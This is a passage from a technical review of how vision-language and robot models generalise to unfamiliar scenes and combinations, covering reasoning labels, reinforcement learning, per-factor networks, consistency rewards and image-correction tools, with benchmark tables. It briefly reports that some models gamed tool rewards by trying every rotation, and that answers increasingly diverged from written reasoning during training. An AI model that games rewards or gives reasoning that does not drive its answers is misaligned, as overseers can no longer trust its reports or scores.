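A model trained only on answers could learn an accidental clue, such as that kettles in the training kitchens usually stand near the window. The rule about swapping left and right works for any objects in any light. But a model can learn to write out the rule while still basing its answer on where the window is.

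Reasoning labels are expensive to write by hand, so researchers usually generate them automatically. In *Progressive Reasoning with Primitive Correction for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (2026), which is about recognising new pairings of objects and attributes, GPT-4o received each image with its correct label and wrote a five-step explanation, which a program then checked. Such a program can confirm that the explanation names the right object and attribute, but it can't easily check whether the other steps describe the picture. A simulator avoids this problem because it records where everything is.

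### Imitation and reinforcement learning

There are two main ways to train a model to reason. One is *imitation*, or ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning labels, in which the model learns to predict each word of the written steps. This can teach it steps it would rarely try on its own. But the model may learn which sentences usually go with which pictures, and then write a plausible sentence about a new picture without using what the picture shows.

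In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes several attempts at each question, and a program scores them by checking the final answer. Training then makes the better attempts more likely. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses a score of 1 for a correct answer in the required format, 0.1 for the format alone and 0 otherwise. If two of eight attempts are correct and the other six only have the right format, the average score is 0.325. Training makes the two attempts above that average more likely and the six below it less likely.

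Reinforcement learning could generalize to new scenes better than imitation, because it doesn't tie the model to anyone's wording and it reinforces any way of examining the image that leads to correct answers. But a lucky guess gets the same reward as careful reasoning, and guesses on a left-or-right question are correct half the time. Reinforcement learning also can't strengthen a step that the model never tries.

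### Reasoning tied to image regions

The best evidence for reasoning labels comes from Ke, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *VIEW2SPACE*. They rendered simulated scenes, such as rooms and streets, from a few widely separated viewpoints, including drones, security cameras and eye-level cameras. Answering a question required combining the views. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open VLM, with each of the three kinds of label, using about 300,000 examples from the same generator, and tested it on 3,591 questions about other scenes.

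The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice and counting questions. For locating objects, it shows the average overlap between the model's box and the correct one, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover together.

| Model | Multiple choice | Counting | Locating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, no extra training | 35.2% | 21.2% | 16.5% |
| Trained on answers only | 36.5% | 50.1% | 47.6% |
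| Trained on reasoning in text | 59.6% | 51.4% | 49.8% |
| Trained on reasoning tied to regions | 64.9% | 55.0% | 69.3% |
| The same model, answering without reasoning | 34.0% | 29.1% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5 | 59.9% | 38.1% | 8.2% |

Reasoning in text added 23 points on multiple-choice questions but very little on counting or locating. Tying the reasoning to image regions added another 5 points on multiple choice, 4 on counting and 20 on locating. The scenes came from the same generator, so these gains are due to the labels and not to better coverage of scenes. Some of the gain in locating may come from practice, because each reasoning label contains extra boxes and the locating test measures how well the model draws boxes.

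The fifth row shows that the model needs to write the steps out. When it had to answer directly, it did little better than before the training, and slightly worse on multiple choice. The training seems to have taught the model a procedure without improving its immediate grasp of a scene, although its direct answers may also have suffered because it had been trained to reason first. Ke, Cai and colleagues found that asking the open models they tested to reason without such training did not raise accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

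On MindCube, a set of multiple-choice questions about real scenes, the trained model scored 70.0%, compared with 36.7% for the untrained Qwen3-VL-4B and 60.8% for the best model trained on MindCube itself. However, the comparison did not include the versions trained on answers or on reasoning in text, so it does not show whether the reasoning or the varied simulated views transferred to real scenes. The main test also did not hold out particular combinations of factors, so it did not measure the unseen-combination gap.

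A model that reasons about regions can also fail by choosing the wrong region. In *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a method in which the model draws a box around the most relevant part of the image, then looks at an enlarged copy of that part alongside the whole image. They tested two VLMs with and without this step on four sets of questions, altering the images in 12 ways that ranged from blur to tiny changes computed to cause errors.

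In tests by Xu and colleagues, adding a step in which the model enlarges parts of the image increased the average relative loss of accuracy on altered images from 18.6% to 26.3%. Even so, accuracy on altered images was higher with the step in 79 of 96 comparisons. Averaged over all results, the alterations reduced accuracy from about 50% to 38% with the step and from 34% to 30% without it, which halved the step's benefit from about 16 percentage points to 8. Xu and colleagues attribute the larger losses to the enlarged parts, because a damaged image can lead the model to enlarge the wrong place.

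These percentages are rough, partly because the test sets seem to have been small. One distortion even raised a model's accuracy on scanned receipts from 9% to 17%, which counts as a loss of −89%. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and blur is not a change of scene. The weakness would still matter for scene changes, because an unusual viewpoint can also make the right region hard to find.

### The same problem in a redrawn diagram

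Imitation worked well in *VIEW2SPACE*, where a program wrote the labels from exact positions. It did worse on the geometry problems in *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, by Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025). They described each of 926 problems as a list of facts, such as "angle ABC is 50°", and drew eight versions of its diagram. Some versions were flipped or rotated, and others had renamed points or extra lines, but the correct answer stayed the same.

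They measured the *consistency rate*, which is the chance that a model gives the same answer for two versions of a diagram. If it gives one answer for six of eight versions and a different answer for the other two, 16 of the 28 pairs match, so the rate is 57%. As with the robustness score in V2R-Bench, a high rate does not imply high accuracy.

Reinforcement learning on image problems made models more consistent, while training them to imitate reasoning about images made them less consistent. Imitation training also made accuracy fall sharply on newly drawn diagrams but not on existing ones. Chung and colleagues suspect that the models had overfit to the look of the usual diagrams.

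This comparison used models that other teams had released, so they differed in training data as well as method. Chung and colleagues note that the datasets for imitating reasoning about images were easier than the text-only ones and led to weaker reasoning. Poor labels may therefore explain much of the harm from imitation, which would be consistent with the better results from exact labels in *VIEW2SPACE*. The diagrams also have no lighting, texture or depth, so models that are robust to redrawn diagrams may not be robust to changes in photographs.

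*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results for both methods. The researchers used an image generator to add true but irrelevant content to 506 pictures, mostly charts, mathematical figures and everyday scenes. People then checked that the correct answers had not changed.

| Model | Original pictures | With a distraction | Drop in points |
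|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0% | 73.7% | 6.3 |
| Its five reasoning versions | 71.9% to 83.4% | 61.3% to 75.3% | 8.1 to 12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.8% | 83.6% | 1.2 |
| Its reasoning version | 85.0% | 81.0% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 3.6 |

All six reasoning versions lost more accuracy than the models they came from, and five were also less accurate on the distracting pictures. MM-Eureka, one of the six, was trained by reinforcement learning without imitation first and lost 9.7 points. The better consistency on redrawn diagrams therefore does not seem to carry over to pictures with irrelevant objects.

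The written reasoning suggests that this happens because a long chain of thought gives the model more opportunities to bring in an irrelevant object. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B mentioned the distraction in 68% of its wrong answers but only 32% of its correct ones, compared with 51% and 35% for the ordinary version. When Sun and colleagues damaged images with noise, blur and similar effects instead, the reasoning versions kept about the same share of their accuracy as the ordinary versions.

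Misleading text can cause similar errors. Zhao and colleagues tested five models on questions about counting and position. All five were based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained with reinforcement learning. Their accuracy fell substantially when the researchers added a false caption or began the model's reasoning with a false statement. Commercial models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost less accuracy, so the problem is not inherent in reasoning about images.

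Even without misleading text, reasoning did not always help. On one set of multi-step questions, all five models scored below the model they started from. Cutting off the written reasoning raised the score of one, SpaceR, from 54.4% to 60.5%.

Zhao and colleagues also found that correct answers often followed reasoning that pointed to a different answer, especially after a false start. During reinforcement learning, accuracy rose while agreement between the reasoning and the answer steadily declined. This is a problem for the whole proposal, because reasoning steps that work in any scene are useful only if the answer depends on them. Rewarding the model for agreement restored it, but combining this reward with misleading examples made training unstable.

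### Errors of perception and errors of inference

A model can fail because it misreads the image or because it draws the wrong conclusion. Training on reasoning should help most with wrong conclusions. In the arrow tests by Fan and colleagues, for example, better reasoning might have helped Qwen2-VL, whose features still contained the arrow's direction, but it could not have helped LLaVA-1.5, which had largely lost the direction before its language model could use it.

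Some details are missing from the image. In *VIEW2SPACE*, accuracy declined gradually as a larger share of the relevant objects was hidden, then collapsed once that share reached about 70%. More training data did not prevent the collapse.

Perception errors also compound when a chain of thought needs several looks at the image. Suppose an answer takes four looks, each correct 90% of the time in familiar scenes and 80% of the time from an unfamiliar viewpoint. If the errors are independent and never corrected, the model gets all four looks right 66% of the time in familiar scenes and 41% of the time from the unfamiliar viewpoint, so a 10-point gap per look becomes a 25-point gap for the answer. *HopChain* (2026) reports that errors often spread through long chains in this way. Its remedy is to train models on questions that require new evidence from the image at every step and end in a number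 that a program can check.

Models reconsider the image less often as their reasoning proceeds. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divided chains of thought into ten equal parts and counted how often the model reconsidered the image and how often it reconsidered its own argument in each part. Reconsidering the argument peaked in the middle, while reconsidering the image declined steadily. Late steps therefore depend mostly on what the model has already written.

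They also split problems into steps that need the image and steps that don't. Models were about 20 points less accurate on the steps that need it, and accuracy on those steps was a better predictor of success on the whole problem than accuracy on the others. Asking ordinary models to reason before answering raised average accuracy by 6.1 points in mathematics and 4.9 on questions about several images, but lowered it by 4.6 points for locating objects and 4.8 for counting. Most of these models are well behind current ones, but we would expect this pattern if reasoning mainly improves inference.

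Perception and inference are partly linked, however. Chung and colleagues tested perception by asking about single facts in a diagram, and inference by giving the whole problem as text. Training models to imitate text-only reasoning, without images, improved their answers about diagrams. Phrases such as "but wait" were more common in answers that had become correct, which suggests that the models sometimes caught a misreading by checking again. Rechecking can help only if the visual features still contain the right information.

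Reinforcement learning reduced both kinds of error together. But many of the problems moved into a third group, in which a model read every tested fact correctly and solved the text version, yet still failed when it had to do both from the diagram. A model that can do each part may therefore still fail to do them together, which contradicts an assumption of the monitor-and-desk argument.

### Robots that write a plan first

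Robot tests show the limits of reasoning when two parts of a scene change together. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the robot model π0 once on ordinary demonstrations and once on demonstrations with written plans. Google's VLM, Gemini, generated the steps from each recording, and the model trained on these plans learned to output what it had done and what came next before moving.

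A third version generated ten possible sequences of movements, ran each in a copy of the simulator, and carried out one whose result GPT-4o judged to match the plan. The table shows average success rates, with 50 attempts per task.

| Change | π0 | With written plans | With plans and checked actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instruction | 73% | 86% | 95% |
| Irrelevant objects added or replaced | 84% | 91% | 98% |
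| New combinations of familiar tasks | 16% | 38% | 53% |
| New viewpoint and background | 28% | 25% | 45% |

Written plans more than doubled success on new combinations of tasks, such as putting the soup and the butter in the basket after training on each paired with other items. This is compositional generalisation across instructions, not scenes. The plans did not help on average when the viewpoint and background changed together.

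The results behind that average differ greatly between tasks. With written plans, success at putting the cream cheese and butter in the basket rose from 34% to 72%, while success at putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it fell from 72% to 2%. Changes this large in both directions may depend more on what each version happened to learn about the images than on the plans.

The plans rarely caused failures. On familiar tasks, the version trained on the smallest dataset wrote a correct plan every time, and most failures came from the movements. Checking the movements helped with every kind of change, but it meant trying ten options in an exact copy of the world, which a real robot does not have. A real robot would need a learned model of what its movements do, and that model might also fail in unfamiliar scenes.

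*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a similar split in a robot model with a separate planner. Its success rate on LIBERO-Plus stayed at 88.6% when the instructions were reworded but fell to 9.8% when the camera position changed. The planner could translate unfamiliar wording into familiar commands, but the model had no component that did the same for an unfamiliar view.

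Robot models that reason without words have done better with new camera views. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) introduces a model whose intermediate reasoning steps are internal vectors. After training only on standard LIBERO scenes, it succeeded 88.4% of the time under camera changes, compared with 80.2% for an earlier model, LaST₀, and 56.4% for OpenVLA-OFT. Under image noise, it succeeded 88.3% of the time, compared with 77.5% for LaST₀. It showed almost no gain on reworded instructions or new starting positions.

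This is nearly the reverse of the pattern for written plans, and it shows that models can improve greatly under new views without being fine-tuned on them. But these models differ in more than their reasoning, so the gains may come from other parts of the design.

### Coverage of the reasoning data

Teaching a model to reason may replace one coverage problem with another, because reasoning steps can combine in as many ways as scene factors. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) studies this in text, using five operations on strings of symbols, such as reversing or rotating them. If operations can repeat, these five allow 125 sequences of three steps and almost 2 million sequences of nine.

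A model that learned each operation separately would need examples of only five operations. Tests with pictures suggest that models don't automatically learn this way. In *COGITAO* (2025), vision models trained on 100,000 examples of transformations on a grid, such as recolouring a shape or cropping its outline. One experiment trained the models on every pairing of three transformations except one, then tested them on the missing pair. Across such tests, the models consistently failed on new combinations.

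Writing out the steps might help, because the second operation would then start from an explicit result, as it does in training. The format of the written steps also matters. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025) trained language models on individual skills and tested them on combinations of three. With the same amount of training data, a format designed to make the steps easier to combine raised accuracy on a string task from 82.3% to 86.7%. On a writing task, most answers still fell short of full marks, though the share that earned them rose from 28.2% to 33.1%.

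More reasoning data of the same kind gives diminishing returns. Ke, Cai and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 300,000 examples and sorted questions by how many relations the model had to follow from one object to the next. Accuracy fell steadily as questions involved more relations, and training on more than about 50,000 examples helped little. They suggest that a single chain of thought commits the model to its early mistakes, and that hard questions may require it to explore several lines of reasoning.

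Models may also need examples of how reasoning goes wrong. During reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues added a caption or an opening line of reasoning to 40% of the counting and spatial questions, and made half of these additions false. Afterwards, false captions did little harm but false openings still caused large losses, so covering both kinds of misleading text in training was enough only for captions.

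None of these experiments measures how much scene coverage a model still needs once it has learned to reason. Measuring this would require varying the scenes and the kinds of reasoning separately, keeping the number of examples fixed and testing on combinations left out of training. *WOVEN* (2026) could supply the data. Its questions are about how actions change a scene, and each is labeled by setting, action and kind of reasoning. Researchers could therefore train a model to predict the results of actions in some settings and to infer actions from their results in others, then test it with the settings swapped. Restaurants and beaches appear only in one of the test sets.

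## Changing the model, the objective or the input

Some remedies leave the training scenes largely unchanged and modify the model's design, its training objective or its input image. Their designers often still have to name the changes the model should withstand, but this is far less work than collecting images that combine them. Even the 13-parameter rendering program has only 13 factors to name. However, a short list of factors is enough only if the remedies for single factors still work when several factors change together.

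### A separate path for each factor

In the first study led by Madan, networks that each predicted one factor did better on missing combinations than a shared network. Camposampiero and colleagues found the same advantage on six datasets. Models with a full sub-network for every factor outperformed the best ordinary design by 21.4% on average, but they needed 300% to 600% more weights than a single network.

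Their cheaper design, the *attribute invariant network*, separates only the first and last layers:

1. For each factor, a small encoder turns the image into a set of features.
2. One shared network processes each of these sets separately.
3. An output layer for that factor converts the result into a label.

If the network gets the colour wrong, training adjusts the colour encoder, the shared network and the colour output layer. It does not change the shape encoder, so the colour labels cannot cause that encoder to learn features that mix colour and shape.

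The table shows how often three versions of a ResNet-18 labelled every factor correctly on combinations left out of training.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Attribute invariant network | Full sub-network per factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (photographs of objects) | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| I-RAVEN (abstract figures) | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| Cars3D (rendered cars) | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
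| CLEVR (rendered blocks) | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |

The shared-network design gained 23.4 points on average across all the datasets and needed only 6.4% to 16% more weights than the ordinary network. I-RAVEN accounts for more than a third of the total gain. The shared network has to run once per factor, so computing time still grows with the number of factors.

Camposampiero and colleagues prove that an error on one factor never updates another factor's encoder, but the prediction for one factor can still depend on another. The shape encoder receives the whole coloured image, so the model can learn to use colour as a shortcut for predicting shape, even without colour labels.

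The designer doesn't have to list combinations of factors, but must name each factor and label it in every training image, which is rarely practical outside rendered scenes. Ordinary networks without this design still failed after up to 240 times as many training steps, and pretrained ones generally did worse than those trained from scratch.

### Several passes through the vision encoder

Most VLMs process an image once, in the same way for every question. *AdaLoop* (Han, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the vision encoder to the question and runs part of it repeatedly. The encoder's first layers process the image once. A group of later layers then runs up to three times, with each repeat taking the previous pass's output as input. A small added module uses the question to rescale and shift the features inside these repeated layers. After each pass, the output goes through the rest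 of the encoder to the language model, which answers the question. The process stops when two answers in a row agree, or after the third pass. The encoder's original weights never change.

Han and colleagues trained small VLMs on 600,000 computer-drawn puzzles of six kinds, including counting objects, tracing paths and solving mazes. They then tested the models on similar puzzles and on puzzles that were harder, followed new drawing rules or looked different.

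| Model | Similar puzzles | Changed puzzles | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, ordinary fine-tuning | 49.9% | 23.9% | 26.0 |
| With the question module, one pass | 60.0% | 30.2% | 29.8 |
| With the question module, repeated passes | 64.6% | 32.4% | 32.2 |
| PaliGemma2-3B, ordinary fine-tuning | 62.6% | 31.5% | 31.1 |
| With the question module, one pass | 72.4% | 40.0% | 32.4 |
| With the question module, repeated passes | 75.2% | 43.9% | 31.3 |

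Accuracy rose on both sets of puzzles, but the gap did not shrink. Most of the improvement came from the question module. Repeating the layers without it raised the Qwen model's score by only one point on similar puzzles and not at all on changed ones.

Three passes take about 1.3 times as much computation as one, or 2.2 times if the model also produces an answer after each pass to determine when to stop. Each training step takes up to 2.9 times as much computation. When Han and colleagues trained the one-pass model for longer with about the same amount of computation, it did slightly better on the puzzles than the model with repeated passes, averaging 49.9% against 48.5%. But it lost more of its general ability, scoring 71.6% on MMBench against 75.5%.

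The method doesn't require the designer to list any scene changes, but it still needs varied training puzzles. Much larger models did better, even without training on these puzzles. On a tenth of the test set, Gemini 4 Argon solved 86.1% of the similar puzzles and 74.7% of the changed ones, writing about 6,100 tokens per answer.

### Correcting a robot's visual features

A robot model may fail from a new camera angle even though it still knows how to do the task. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, argue that the new angle shifts the visual features, while the part of the model that plans movements still works. To test this, they froze π0.5 and inserted a correction between the two parts:

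corrected feature = (1 + γ) × feature + β

Each of the 2,048 features has its own γ and β, shared across all images, so the model learns only 4,096 parameters. It learns them from one human demonstration per task, recorded from the new viewpoint.

On LIBERO tasks with new camera positions, this method raised the success rate from 48.5% to 87.1%. Another version, which makes small adjustments inside the vision encoder, reached 90.8% with 4.7 million trainable parameters. Fine-tuning the whole model, with 467 million trainable parameters, reached 90.3%.

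If the representation were additive, so that a new camera angle added the same vector to the features of every scene, a suitable β would subtract that vector and restore the original features exactly. The large gain from such a simple correction suggests that the effect of viewpoint is partly additive. But the correction is learned from the movements in the demonstrations, so it may help without restoring the original features.

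The demonstrations show the test viewpoint, so it is no longer new to the model. In effect, the method adds the missing viewpoint to the training data, but with 40 demonstrations instead of the 20,000 used to retrain OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus. Li and colleagues also tested that retrained model on their own camera positions.

| Model | Small camera shift | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, retrained on LIBERO-Plus | 88.1% | 65.5% | 42.1% |
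| π0.5, with adjusted vision encoder | 94.6% | 90.0% | 87.9% |

The models differ in design, so the rows do not isolate the effect of the method. But the steep decline in the first row supports the earlier suspicion that varied camera data improve robustness only near the angles they contain.

Almost all of the improvement was for viewpoint. Without correction, π0.5 already succeeded 93.5% to 96.2% of the time under new lighting, textures and image noise, and neither version raised any of these rates by more than 1.1 points. Li and colleagues tested each change separately. If the effects are additive, combining the corrections for a camera angle and for dim light might handle both changes at once, without the need to record them together. That would be easy to test in a simulator.

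### Rewarding correct answers to both views

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each correct answer, whether or not the model can also answer correctly when the image changes. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduced ConsistRoll, which splits the same total number of attempts evenly between the original image and a rotated copy. Each correct attempt earns 1 point. ConsistRoll also pairs each attempt on the original with one on the copy and gives both an extra 0.5 points if both are correct.

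Suppose all four attempts on the original are correct, but only two of the four on the copy are. Each attempt in the two successful pairs scores 1.5 points. In the other two pairs, the attempt on the original scores 1 and the one on the copy scores 0. The average is 1, so training favours the attempts in successful pairs, discourages the wrong answers and treats the other two correct answers as neutral. If the program scored the images separately, the four correct attempts on the original would all score the same as their average, and the model would learn nothing from them.

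If the model is right with probability *p* on the original and *q* on the copy, the expected reward per attempt is

(*p* + *q*)/2 + 0.5*pq*.

With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.5, a small improvement on the copy raises this reward by 0.95 times its size, while the same improvement on the original raises it by 0.75 times. The bonus therefore puts more weight on the view where the model performs worse.

Zou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B mainly on geometry problems and tested it on 754 diagrams with rotated copies. After ordinary reinforcement learning, rotation turned 65 correct answers wrong and 55 wrong answers correct. With ConsistRoll, it turned 43 correct answers wrong and 51 wrong answers correct. The average robustness gap after ordinary reinforcement learning was only 1.3 points because most of the changes cancelled out. The number of changed answers is therefore a better measure of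 the improvement.

The bonus helped more than the rotated images alone. Across several benchmarks, a larger model averaged 54.9% with ordinary reinforcement learning, 55.4% with rotated images but no bonus, and 57.5% with a bonus of 0.5. Bonuses of 0.3 and 0.7 gave 56.4% and 56.1%, so part of the advantage of 0.5 may be luck.

The designer has to choose the change in advance and know which questions will keep the same answer. Rotating a diagram does not alter the size of an angle, but it can alter which object is on the left. The 754 test pairs also used rotation, so they do not show whether the model became more consistent under other changes. Applying this kind of reward to a change of viewpoint would be harder because it requires a second image of the same scene, which a simulator can provide but a single photograph can't.

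### Penalising the use of the background

Setpal and Liu's attempt to mix objects and backgrounds worked on Waterbirds but failed on Spawrious. They had more consistent success with *context-regularised cross-entropy*, a loss function that penalises a network for any use of the background. It applies to convolutional networks in which each label's score is a sum of contributions from the cells of a coarse grid over the image. For each cell, the method subtracts the contribution to a rival label from the contribution to the correct label. A mask marks which cells show the object.

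Evidence for the correct label lowers the ordinary loss wherever in the image it comes from. The new loss treats evidence from the object's cells the same way. For background cells, it adds the size of any difference in evidence between labels as a penalty, whichever label the difference favours.

Suppose there are two labels, and the image shows a waterbird on water. The object's cells favour "waterbird" by 2, and the background cells all favour it too, by 3 in total. The ordinary loss is log(1 + e⁻⁵), or about 0.007, so training barely changes the network. The new loss is log(1 + e⁻²⁺³), or about 1.31. If the network stops using the background, the new loss falls to log(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.13.

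The table shows accuracy for a ResNet-50 with the usual 7 by 7 grid and with a finer 14 by 14 grid.

| Test | Ordinary loss, 7 × 7 | New loss, 7 × 7 | New loss, 14 × 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, changed backgrounds | 41.7% | 73.3% | 79.1% |
| Spawrious, medium | 79.5% | 91.3% | 92.4% |
| Spawrious, hard | 81.5% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| ImageNet-BG | 74.8% | 75.8% | 76.8% |
| Waterbirds, usual backgrounds | 98.7% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
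| ImageNet, original images | 82.9% | 81.9% | 81.3% |

The gains were large on the small datasets and slight on ImageNet-BG. Accuracy on unchanged images fell by 1 to 4 points, since the background is often a useful clue. On Waterbirds, mixing objects and backgrounds to supply the missing combinations still worked better.

The designer has to specify where the object ends and the background begins, but not which backgrounds might appear. This is an advantage over methods that need a list of changes, although the loss does not help with unfamiliar poses or viewpoints. Training requires a mask for every image, though a segmentation model can produce a rough one, and masks are not needed once the network is trained.

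Even with the new loss, accuracy on Waterbirds was 15 to 21 points lower with changed backgrounds than with the usual ones. One reason may be that each cell's features also depend on pixels well outside the cell, so background information can still reach the object's cells. Setpal and Liu say that the method does not extend naturally to vision transformers, in which information mixes even more freely across the image.

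### Continuous targets for image generators

Farid and colleagues investigated why generators with continuous outputs drew new combinations well while one with discrete outputs did not. The discrete model, MaskGIT, represents an image as a grid of codes from a fixed list and learns to choose the right code for each hidden position. If the right code is for red, its training penalizes a code for a slightly darker red as much as one for green. The main continuous model, DiT, predicts numerical values, so its training penalizes small errors less than large ones.

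The two models differ in other ways too, so Farid and colleagues changed the differences one at a time:

- DiT eventually did about equally well whether the system that compresses its images was discrete or continuous.
- A model that fills in hidden parts of an image, as MaskGIT does, but predicts continuous values also combined factors well.
- Replacing MaskGIT's choice between codes with a smooth distribution over continuous values greatly improved its results on new combinations. Switching from that distribution to DiT's training objective added much less.

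They also trained MaskGIT on an extra task, predicting continuous internal features of the hidden parts from the visible ones. MaskGIT then generated new combinations better, but it still did worse than the continuous models. Discrete generators produce images faster, so a partial improvement could still be useful.

A test on driving videos supports the same conclusion. Farid and colleagues trained a continuous and a discrete version of a video model called Orbis with the same amount of compute. The training videos showed cars going straight both by day and at night, but turning left or right at only one of those times. The continuous version scored 161% and 207% higher than the discrete one on the two missing combinations, although both scores were low.

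A continuous objective does not require a list of changes, but the designer still names factors when labelling the training images, and the labels must be nearly complete. Orbis is an exception because it receives only earlier video frames, and its low scores suggest that the task is much harder without labels. Farid and colleagues can only speculate about why continuous objectives help, and they did not test recognition models, so it is unknown whether VLMs would benefit.

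### Rotating or repairing the image first

A model can also correct an image before it answers, as a person might turn a page round or hold it up to a mirror. Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Programming Vision*, tested how well models read text in rotated and flipped images. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.1% on the original images, 67.9% on upside-down ones and 39.4% on mirrored ones. GPT-4o fell from 83.1% to 12.9% on images flipped top to bottom.

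Their method, CodeVision, teaches models to do something similar. The model writes a short program that rotates, flips or crops the image, receives the result, and either answers or edits the image again. It is first trained to imitate about 5,000 worked examples from GPT-5, then trained with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 problems. Each problem comes with a list of the tools it requires, chosen from three rotations, two flips and cropping, and the model is rewarded for using them as well as for answering correctly.

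Some models learned to collect tool rewards by trying every rotation, so Guo and colleagues added a penalty for unnecessary steps. Another bonus encourages tools that are not on the list, such as increasing the contrast, if attempts that use them succeed more often. Guo and colleagues report that the training greatly improved several Qwen models and that these models also began to use tools that were not in the reinforcement learning data.

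The designer therefore has to name six operations, but the model can go beyond them. But these changes are unusually easy to undo. Rotating an image back restores it completely, whereas editing a photograph of the front of a car cannot reveal what is behind it.

The agent that Wu and colleagues built for RoboStressBench also tries to correct changes that can't be exactly reversed. A small VLM, Qwen3-VL-4B, first picks the main problem in the image from a list of 16, such as darkness, glare, an unusual viewpoint or a partly hidden object. An image-editing model then corrects that problem, for example by brightening a dark scene or enlarging a small target. The VLM then answers using both the original and the edited image.

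This raised accuracy on the benchmark from 43.2% to 49.0% without training, about the same as the 49.7% that the 8-billion-parameter version of the model scored without help. The edited image alone gave 48.9%, so nearly all of the gain came from the editing. The method needs an extra call to the VLM and a run of the image editor for each question. The editor can alter or invent details, which is dangerous if a robot acts on the answer.

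The agent's list contains the same 16 problems that define the benchmark, so the result does not show how it would handle an unlisted problem. It may also overlook changes that look mild, since Saxena and colleagues found that how severe a distortion looks is a poor guide to the harm it does. The agent corrects only the main problem, so if a photograph is both dark and taken from an unusual angle, it will address one and leave the other. Wu and colleagues note that such problems often occur together in real scenes.
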